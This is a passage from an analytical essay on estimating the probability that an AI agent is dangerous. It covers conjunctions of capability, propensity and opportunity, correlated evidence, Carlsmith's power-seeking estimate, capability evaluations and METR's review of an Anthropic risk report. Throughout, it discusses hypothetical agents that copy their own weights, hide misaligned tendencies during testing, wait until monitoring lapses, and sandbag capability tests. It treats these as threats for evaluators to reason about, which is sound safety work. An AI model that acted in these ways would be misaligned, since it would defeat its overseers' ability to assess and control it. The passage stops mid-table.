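Unlike the rule for danger, the last step of their system adds the intent and capability scores. An aircraft with full hostile intent and no capability still gets 6 out of 10, and three extra points of intent raise the threat as much as three points spread over both conditions. That may be acceptable for deciding which aircraft to watch. For a harm that requires every condition, adding the scores brings back the mistake of treating several signs of one condition as signs of different conditions.

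### When signs of one condition overlap

All the calculations so far assume that repeated tests of a condition are conditionally independent, which makes them look more informative than they usually are. Suppose the evaluator stages three situations in which the agent could copy its weights unasked, and it copies them every time. An agent without the tendency might do this 4% of the time because it mistakes the copying for an authorised backup. If the three situations resemble each other, an agent that misreads one will probably misread the next. If it does so half the time, and an agent with the tendency that copied once copies again 90% of the time, the second result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, instead of the 20 it would have if the tests were independent. If the corresponding probabilities for the third result are 0.95 and 0.8, its ratio is 1.19.

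Together, the three overlapping results have a ratio of 42.75 for propensity, compared with 8,000 if they were independent. They raise the probability of danger to 16.5%, while independent results would raise it to 20.0%. The difference is modest because doubt about capability and opportunity already limits the probability of danger. With one positive result each for capability and opportunity as well, that probability would be 73.2% with the three overlapping propensity results and 88.5% with three independent ones.

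Tests can look different without being independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish lines of evidence that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories from lines that are probabilistically independent. They argue that, contrary to a common assumption, such differences are not enough to justify extra confidence when the lines agree.

In an extreme case, again with invented numbers, an evaluator gives an agent three capability tests with different files, servers and operating systems. A capable agent passes each with probability 0.8, independently. An incapable agent passes only if it memorised a published set of solutions during training, which is true of 4% of incapable agents, and those agents pass all three. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.04 = 20, two passes have a ratio of 0.64/0.04 = 16, and three have a ratio of 0.512/0.04 =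 12.8. Three passes are weaker evidence of capability than one, because a capable agent would often fail at least one test and an agent that had memorised the solutions would not. An evaluator who multiplied the three single-pass ratios would get 8,000.

### Evidence that moves the whole and the parts in opposite directions

The rule of combining evidence within each condition misses findings about how the conditions go together, such as the finding about training that doubled the probability of danger without changing any single condition. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, prove the stronger result that evidence can make a conjunction more probable while making each of its parts less probable. They imagine a reviewer who rejects a grant proposal based on such a case because everyone in the field knows that the evidence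 counts against both hypotheses, though the researcher may be right that it supports their conjunction.

An example with two conditions shows this. Suppose 100 agents divide as follows, and the company learns that its own agent came from a particular training run. That run taught each agent both the skill and the tendency to copy its weights, or neither. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the condition that Atkinson and his co-authors derive.

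| Agents | From the training run | Not from the run | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and propensity | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Capability only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Propensity only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Before the finding, capability and propensity each have a probability of 54%, and the probability of both is 36%. Of the 36 agents from the run, 18 have both the capability and the propensity and the other 18 have neither, so all three probabilities become 50%. The finding makes each condition slightly less probable but the combination much more probable. An assessor who reported on each condition separately would describe two mildly reassuring results, and multiplying the two probabilities would give 25%, half the true figure.

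An identity explains the result. For any two conditions,

Pr(C and P) = Pr(C) + Pr(P) − 1 + Pr(neither)

In the example, the first two terms fall by 4 points each, but the probability that an agent has neither condition rises by 22 points, from 28% to 50%. The net result is a 14-point rise, from 36% to 50%. The finding ruled out agents with exactly one condition, which had counted toward the probability of one condition or the other but not toward the probability of both together.

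Atkinson and colleagues show that the result holds under nine standard measures of support, including the likelihood ratio and Z. It also holds when some mixed agents remain. If five agents from the run have only capability and five have only propensity, and the other groups change slightly to accommodate them, capability and propensity can each fall from 56% to 50% while the combination rises from 34% to 38.6%. They set most of the probabilities equal to one another to keep the search manageable, so their proof shows that such cases exist but gives little indication of how often they occur in practice.

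Evidence can also make capability and propensity each more probable while making the combination less probable. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents have both conditions, 20 have only capability, 20 have only propensity and 50 have neither. A finding then rules out all but 31 of them, leaving 15 with only capability, 15 with only propensity and one with both. The probabilities of capability and propensity each rise from 30% to 52%, but the probability of both falls from 10% to 3%. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, proves that this cannot happen if the evidence also makes it more probable that both hypotheses are false. The probability that both are true equals the sum of their individual probabilities and the probability that both are false, minus one, so if those three probabilities rise, it must rise as well.

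A pure capability test cannot produce either reversal, because it always moves the probability of danger in the same direction as the probability of capability. Reversals require evidence that depends on a combination of conditions, such as facts about how the agent was trained. An evaluator who has such a fact should apply it to the combinations before she reports on any single condition.

### Why people misjudge conjunctions

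The evaluator who arrived at 99.4% gave danger a higher probability than one of the conditions it requires. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and people commit it even when they aren't multiplying probabilities. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single and outspoken, and had cared about discrimination and social justice when she was a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

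Experts also judged two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. When practising physicians directly compared the possible symptoms of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, an average of 91% ranked a common symptom together with a rare one as more probable than the rare one alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations.

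The most relevant experiment for a risk assessor concerned a motive. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several statements about him by probability. When one statement was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the statement that he was a drug addict. When it added that he did this to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher. Adding the motive can only reduce the probability, since he might have killed for another reason, but it makes a better story. A scenario in which an agent copies its weights to avoid being replaced is likely to have the same appeal.

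The same bias affects judgments that an agent is harmless. Tversky and Kahneman note that scenarios make an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps seem likelier than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Danger is the first kind of outcome and harmlessness is the second, because an agent is harmless if any condition fails for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit errors, though, so their error rates do not show how often people make such errors in ordinary work.

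Tversky and Kahneman attribute the conjunction fallacy to people judging probability by how well a description fits. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, propose instead that people judge well how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis, then report the better-supported one as more probable. The sketch of Linda strongly supports the claim that she is a feminist and does not support the claim that she is a bank teller, so it supports "feminist bank teller" more than "bank teller".

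A roulette example from Atkinson and his co-authors separates the two questions. A wheel has the numbers 1 to 10, and the game master reveals that the winning number is prime. One gambler has bet on 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and another on 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The news raises each gambler's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. The chance that both have won, which requires a 3 or a 5, rises from 1/5 to 1/2. That is a larger increase, but a joint win is still less likely than a win for either gambler. Atkinson and his co-authors expect many people to call the joint win the most probable outcome, although they did not test this.

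Schupbach's *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?* (2008) challenged the proposal with experiments in which people committed the fallacy in cases that did not meet the proposed conditions, and tended not to commit it in some cases that did. Tentori and Crupi's *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (2012) replied that these results, read properly, do not undermine the proposal. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) then ran four studies that varied separately how probable the added claim seemed and how strongly the evidence supported it, and found that the fallacy varied with the support. Confusing support with probability is therefore a plausible cause of the fallacy, though Schupbach's cases suggest that it isn't the only one. In the running example, a positive propensity result supports danger but not capability, so the same confusion could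 lead someone to judge danger more probable than capability.

People make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. In one problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share dropped to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when they also asked first how many were over 55. An evaluator can present her results as counts too. Of 1,000 agents that produce one positive result on each condition, about 952 are capable, 690 have the propensity, 930 have an open route, and 611 have all three.

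## When the conditions depend on each other

The evaluator's figure of 61.1% holds only if the three conditions were unrelated before she ran any tests. The chain rule gives the right answer whether or not they were:

Pr(D) = Pr(C) × Pr(P | C) × Pr(O | C and P)

The second factor is the probability that a capable agent has the propensity, and the third is the probability that an agent with both has an open route. If the conditions are independent, the terms after the vertical bars don't change the probabilities, and the rule reduces to the product of the three separate probabilities.

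Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gives better agents wider permissions, so 60% of capable agents and 20% of incapable ones have an open route. Suppose also that 16% of capable agents and 4% of incapable ones tend to copy their weights, and that this tendency is unrelated to access among equally capable agents. If half of all agents are capable, the separate probabilities of capability, propensity and opportunity are still 50%, 10% and 40%. But the probability of danger is now 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.6 = 4.8%, more than twice the 2% calculated by assuming independence.

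Because the conditions are linked, a test result on one also changes the probabilities of the others. A pass on the evaluator's capability test raises the probability of propensity from 10% to 15.4% and that of opportunity from 40% to 58.1%. The probability of danger rises to 9.1%, compared with 3.8% under independence. One positive result on each condition raises it to 76.0%. The separate probabilities are then 99.2%, 78.9% and 96.7%, and their product is 75.7%, which is almost right. Most of the error in the 61.1% would therefore come from updating each condition in isolation, and very little from multiplying at the end.

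### Why the conditions may go together

The clearest link is from capability to opportunity, because people give access to systems that are good at their jobs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) compares advanced AI systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than their keepers. Scientists confine the chimps to a laboratory at first. But if a pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to use them, and those who refused would fall behind competitors who didn't. As the chimps were used more widely, they would encounter more situations in which they would benefit from seeking power. Similarly, an agent that can repair the company's storage system is more likely to get the credentials for it.

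Propensity can raise or lower opportunity, depending on whether the company can detect it. Carlsmith doesn't expect people to deploy a system on purpose if its faults make it obviously useless, so a visible tendency to misbehave can reduce a system's access. If the company noticed odd behaviour and restricted the agents responsible, so that only 20% of capable agents with the tendency had an open route, the probability of danger would be 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.2 = 1.6%. A hidden tendency can increase opportunity, because a system that seeks more influence has a reason to behave well in testing so that its developers will deploy it.

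Capability and propensity are connected because the same training produces a model's skills and its habits, but it is disputed whether more capable models have stronger or weaker harmful tendencies. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

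If Thorstad is right, Pr(P | C) is lower than Pr(P), and assuming independence overstates the danger. His test with GPT-4o is weak evidence for this, because it shows that the model recognises a wrong act described to it, while propensity concerns what a system does when it has the chance. Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he says that a sophisticated system should understand what behaviour people want to see, even if its own objectives are different. He also expects misaligned systems to make fewer revealing mistakes as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Greater capability could therefore reduce the misbehaviour that evaluators observe without reducing the propensity.

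### The Fréchet bounds

An evaluator who knows the three separate probabilities but not how the conditions are related can still work out the highest and lowest possible probability of danger. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, Pr(C) + Pr(P) + Pr(O) − 2) ≤ Pr(D) ≤ min(Pr(C), Pr(P), Pr(O))

The upper bound holds because the chance that all the conditions hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the chances that each condition fails, the same sum used earlier to show that the evaluator's 42.6% was too low.

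With probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the probability of danger can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Out of 100 agents, 10 have the tendency. If all 10 are among the 50 incapable agents, none is dangerous, and if all 10 are capable and have an open route, all 10 are dangerous. The 2% that independence gives and the 4.8% in the example above are both in this range. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.69 and 0.93, roughly those the evaluator reached after one positive result on each condition, the range is 57% to 69%.

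The two ranges are similar in width, at 10 and 12 percentage points, but the upper bound is five times the figure for independence in the first case and only 1.13 times in the second. A company that refused to release any agent with more than a 5% chance of danger would need to know about dependence only in the first case. In percentage points, dependence makes the most difference when all three conditions are uncertain. If each has a probability of two-thirds, the probability of danger could be anywhere from 0 to 67%.

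The upper bound also shows why two safety arguments that give the same figure can differ in strength. Suppose one company shows that its agent has a propensity of 0.1%. The probability of danger is then at most 0.1%, however the conditions are related. Another company estimates the probability of each condition at 10% and multiplies the three to get 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. If they aren't, the probability of danger could be as high as 10%.

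### Correlated uncertainty

The conditions may be independent in fact while an evaluator's errors about them are not. Suppose that two factors are either both 0.1 or both 0.9, and that she thinks these cases equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so she might multiply the averages and get 0.25. But the joint probability is 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, and the average of those is 0.41. For any two uncertain probabilities p and q,

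average of pq = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance measures how much the two vary together, and here it is 0.16. If the covariance were zero, multiplying the averages would give the exact answer, even if the evaluator were very unsure of both numbers.

In the running example, propensity and opportunity could both depend on how carefully the company works. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the company is careful and its agent has a propensity of 0.04 and an opportunity of 0.3, and a 25% chance that it is careless and the figures are 0.28 and 0.7. These invented numbers again average 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying the averages gives 4%, but the chance that both conditions hold is 0.75 × 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.7 = 5.8%. With capability at 0.5 and unrelated to the other two, the probability of danger is 2.9%. The evaluator can avoid the mistake by calculating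 the probability of danger for each kind of company and then averaging the results.

The problem gets worse with rougher estimates. Engineers can assess a power grid by dividing it into generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that such methods fit AI poorly, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts like that and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. They recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, which reflect how little assessors know. But if the band for each of three conditions spans a factor of 10, their product spans a factor of 1,000. The ends of that range are improbable if the three errors are unrelated, and much more likely if all three estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, such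 as that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security analysts had much the same argument about protecting American infrastructure. Several methods for setting priorities calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is usually the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that these methods can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most.

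The formula leaves out correlations between its factors, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents are both certainly capable. For the first, propensity and opportunity each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, so the probability of danger is 0.25. For the second, each has a probability of 0.4, but they always occur together, so the probability of danger is 0.4. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 for the first agent and 0.16 for the second. A company that used these products to assign its only monitor would choose the first agent, although the second is more likely to be dangerous. This example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice, but it refutes any claim that the product always ranks risks correctly.

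Cox's other concern was that attackers adapt. Terrorists who learn which sites have guards can choose a different site, so the threat to each one depends on the defences at all of them. As quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses one. An AI agent might adapt in a similar way. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system could behave well long after deployment, until the benefits of seizing power outweighed the risk of detection. Its propensity would then depend on the monitoring, and an evaluator who measured it under close supervision couldn't reuse the result after the supervision ended. A weakness of two-level models is that they assume an opponent who pursues its goals consistently, and Thorstad notes that it isn't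 obvious that AI systems do.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was milder than Cox's criticism. The committee called risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence a philosophically suitable way to break risk into parts. It also cited Cox's point that the pitfalls of risk analysis tools are sometimes minor and sometimes invalidate the results, and gave this as a reason for the department to employ its own experts. The two positions are compatible, because a function of three factors need not be their simple product. The chain rule keeps the three parts while allowing each to depend on the others. Cox's point about adaptation is harder to answer, because every change in the safeguards can change the conditional probabilities.

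### Dividing a harm into stages

An evaluator can also divide a single condition into steps. To copy itself, the agent must find the weights, read them, move them without corrupting them, set up a server and start the copy. If she judges each step to be 70% likely and multiplies, the probability of capability is 0.7⁵, or 17%. But these steps require similar skills. If an agent that has completed the earlier steps has a 95% chance of completing each later one, the probability is 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or 57%. The Fréchet bounds for five steps at 70% are 0 and 70%, so the 17% depends as much on the assumption of independence as on her judgement of the steps.

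Carlsmith's report contains a well-known estimate of this kind, the probability that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe (a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects) by 2070. These systems make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
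|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
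| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%.

Every probability after the first is conditional on the premises above it, as the chain rule requires. Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions, which is reasonable because he disputes particular premises and doesn't multiply. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities would count the same doubts twice. On Carlsmith's figures, for instance, the fifth premise has an unconditional probability of about 5.4%, nearly all of it from cases where the first four also hold. The probability that all five hold is therefore close to 5.4%, but multiplying 5.4% by the 13.5% for the first four would give 0.7%.

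A conditional probability also depends on what the earlier premise claims. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. It is easy to believe that future systems will be misaligned in that sense, but that gives little reason to expect them to seize power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he values other things too. An argument can go wrong if it uses a weak meaning of misalignment to make one premise probable and a strong meaning to make the next one probable.

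### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that dividing events into stages is a bad way to estimate probabilities. His main example, in the Alignment Forum entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25%. The entry allows that 2% might have been a fair forecast in advance. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

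Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three faults that Yudkowsky sees in estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Forecasters don't adjust their later probabilities enough for the success of the earlier stages. They forget that an outcome can happen without some of the stages. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a list with enough stages makes anything look improbable.

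Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the method more than the subject. He also thinks that if the first few stages happen, some underlying force has probably produced them, and the same force would make the later stages more likely. His own estimate was 77% with a three-premise version and 69% with the six-premise version, although he knew about the bias and was trying to allow for it.

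Carlsmith anticipated much of this. His report lists similar biases and adds a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The match is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. In his replies to Soares, he argues that some claims really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He says to estimate the parts and multiply, because one vague question would hide how improbable the prediction is. When one factor drives several stages, he recommends making it a premise of its own, which is the same remedy as working out separate answers for a careful and a careless company.

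Soares also objects that Carlsmith assumes catastrophe requires many things to happen, so that humanity survives if any one premise fails. He sketches the reverse case, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that the argument depends on whether survival requires all three, since humanity might, for example, survive with less time.

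Kaufman defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, but Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He admits one mistake in his first version, where the categories for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also notes that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rate for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are too few to show that the method does worse than a direct guess.

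The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying through many stages gives a wrong answer only if some of the probabilities are wrong. If dividing a question changes a forecaster's answer, as it did for Soares, the two sets of probabilities are inconsistent, but the change alone doesn't show which is mistaken. Part of the objection doesn't apply to capability, propensity and opportunity, because the definition of danger makes all three necessary. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises are not strictly necessary, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen some other way. The steps within a condition are often optional too, since an agent that can't set up a server might persuade a person to do it.

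Carlsmith also tested how much his answer depended on the inputs. Low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing values at random from a range for each premise narrowed the spread somewhat, but he notes that this misses certain correlations. If one mistaken belief would make the estimates for several premises too low, they will tend to be low together, and random draws that treat them as unrelated will rarely produce high totals.

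### Routes that share a condition

Often a harm can happen in several ways, and each additional way can raise the total probability. An agent might send its weights out directly, hide them in a software update or persuade an employee to copy them. Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm in one risk report. If eight pathways each had a 2% chance of ending in harm, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9%.

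But all eight routes may depend on the same propensity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a tendency to get its weights out by any means, and that, if it does, each route has an independent 20% chance of being within its skill and open to it. Each route still has a 2% chance of harm, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁸) = 8.3%. Adding routes cannot raise it above 10%, because an agent without the tendency uses none of them. This dependence between routes lowers the probability that at least one succeeds, even though dependence between the conditions of a single route can raise the probability of danger, as in the chain-rule example.

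Ignoring the shared condition can therefore make an agent look much too dangerous. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternatives can make an outcome look too probable, the reverse of the error that Yudkowsky attacks. An evaluator who never puts a route below 2% and lists 30 routes would reach at least 45% overall if she treated them as independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, have the opposite worry. They object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula, because the factors that matter differ between pathways. For example, a person can do severe harm by misusing a system that has little autonomy. They add that blocking one pathway shows little about overall risk until someone has examined the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

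The same reasoning applies when many companies deploy similar systems. Carlsmith warns that small risks from separate deployments can add up, but he also notes that safety-relevant properties of AI systems can be correlated, for instance because all developers face the same difficulty in making systems safe. Suppose 50 deployments each have a 1% chance of causing a harm. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 39.5%. Now suppose a deployment can cause the harm only if a shared training method has a flaw. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and each deployment then has a separate 10% chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. But the bad case is worse, because if the flaw exists, about five of the 50 deployments will cause the harm.

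A shared condition also changes which test is worth running. In the example with eight routes, completely closing one route lowers the total only from 8.3% to 7.9%, because the agent can still use the other seven. Evidence that cuts the probability of the shared propensity from 10% to 1% lowers the total to 0.8%. Proof that the agent has the propensity would raise the total to 83%, even with each route's chance of success still at 20%.

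## Capability tests as evidence

The calculations so far assumed the evaluator knew that a capable agent passes her copying test 80% of the time and an incapable one 4%. In practice she observes only a score. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, she has to estimate how often capable and incapable agents would each get that score.

### From task scores to a likelihood ratio

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) divides a capability evaluation into four steps, which evaluators often take without writing them down. They identify the component abilities the harm requires and how these depend on each other, design tasks for each component, run the tasks to estimate the probability that the model can solve each one, and combine the results into a probability for the whole ability. The last step raises the problem of dependent stages again,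 since the tasks often need similar skills.

The tasks also have to resemble the real harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator's replica of the company's storage is simpler than the real storage, so one in five of the agents that could not copy the real weights passes as often as a capable agent, 80% of the time. The other four in five still pass 4% of the time. Incapable agents then pass 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 19.2% of the time, and the likelihood ratio for a pass drops from 20 to 4.2. A pass raises the probability of capability from 50% to 81%, where the original test would have raised it to 95%.

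Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a trial in its February 2026 *Risk Report* in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, but all of them made critical errors. The trial tested only written plans, so even a very high score would leave doubt about whether anyone could carry out the plan. Anthropic also used the Opus 4 result to assess a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, without repeating the trial, so the result may understate the newer model's capability.

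A capability score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Anthropic scores some virology tasks by whether the model succeeds within five attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time. The better measure depends on the harm. A failed attempt to copy the model's weights would probably alert the company, so the evaluator should use the single-attempt rate there.

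Reducing a score to pass or fail discards information. On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the designer chose to represent an entry-level researcher. Suppose 5% of capable agents and 3% of incapable ones score just above the pass mark on the evaluator's test. A narrow pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5/3, or about 1.7, although passes in general have a ratio of 20. She should therefore compare how probable the observed score is for capable and incapable agents, rather than how probable a pass is.

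All of this assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Elicitation is the work of getting it to do so, by improving its instructions, its tools or its training for the task. Anthropic's report shows how much elicitation can change a result. In a test of speeding up computer code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With the standard setup it achieved less than half that, which is below the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

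### Why a low score is weaker evidence

An incapable agent can get a high score by luck, by memorising the answers or through a scoring error, and evaluators can check for all three. A capable agent can get a low score for many more reasons, such as misreading the instructions, lacking a tool, running out of time or refusing the task, and an evaluator may not find out which of these happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable agent passes 95% of the time if the evaluator has set the test up well, and an incapable one passes 4% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the setup is so poor that a capable agent does no better than an incapable one.

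| | Setup certainly good | 30% chance of a poor setup |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agent passes | 95% | 67.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 23.8 | 16.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.052 | 0.34 |
| Effect of a failure on the odds of capability | divides them by 19 | divides them by 3 |

Doubt about the setup weakens a pass only a little, but it makes a failure much less informative. Repeating tests with the same setup doesn't remove this doubt. If the setup is poor, a capable agent fails as often as an incapable one, so the combined ratio cannot go below 0.3, however many failures there are. Starting from 50%, the probability of capability therefore cannot fall below 23%. To get it lower, the evaluator has to improve the elicitation or find evidence that it was good enough.

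Balesni and colleagues add that elicitation techniques improve quickly, so a model that fails today may succeed with next year's tools, even without retraining. They suggest that evaluators either get close to the model's best performance or use past improvements in elicitation to estimate how far short their tests fall. If the model's weights might leak, the estimate has to account for years of other people's work on it.

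### When tests saturate

A high score is weak evidence of capability when the test is too easy. If agents that could do the harm get a high score 99% of the time, and agents that fall well short of that capability get one 95% of the time, a high score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. A low score would still count strongly against the capability, but a good enough model hardly ever gets one.

Anthropic tested whether its models could automate research and development (R&D) in AI. Automated R&D could speed up progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or gives AI systems with dangerous goals a chance to act on them. Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote that they no longer helped to rule the capability out.

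Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the risk report, none thought so, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same option. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%". It also criticised the framing, because staff could read in the survey's title and first line that Anthropic would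 use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

Five of the 16 had first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the staff hard. But it pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review, and in a second version assumed Anthropic would correct it.

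A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the follow-up mattered. Suppose staff answer independently, and each answers "unlikely" 80% of the time if the model falls short of the threshold and 60% of the time if it meets it. Sixteen "unlikely" answers then have a likelihood ratio of (0.6/0.8)¹⁶ = 0.01, which is strong evidence against the capability. Eleven "unlikely" answers and five others have a ratio of 0.75¹¹ × 2⁵ = 1.35, which slightly favours it. The miscounted answer matters far less, since leaving it out only changes the first ratio from 0.010 to 0.013. Even 0.01 exaggerates the strength of the survey, because colleagues who use the same model for similar work and read the same questions do not answer independently.

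METR also questioned Anthropic's choice of which capability to rule out. Research could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Ruling out a demanding version of a capability is little evidence against a weaker version that is still dangerous.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Its conclusion covers Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and explicitly excludes the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

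### Sandbagging links capability and propensity

Until now, the agent's score has depended on its capability and the quality of the test, but not on its propensity. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes the score depend on propensity too. An agent that tends to copy its weights has a reason to fail the copying test if it can tell it is being tested, because a pass would lead the company to restrict its access. An agent without the tendency has less to gain from failing.

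Suppose the evaluator runs a new test. The invented probabilities of a low score are 0.95 for an agent without the capability, 0.1 for one with the capability but no harmful propensity, and 0.5 for one with both. The priors are still 50% for capability and 10% for propensity, and the two are independent before the test.

| Capability | Propensity | Prior | Chance of a low score | Prior × chance | Probability after a low score |
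|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 4.6% |
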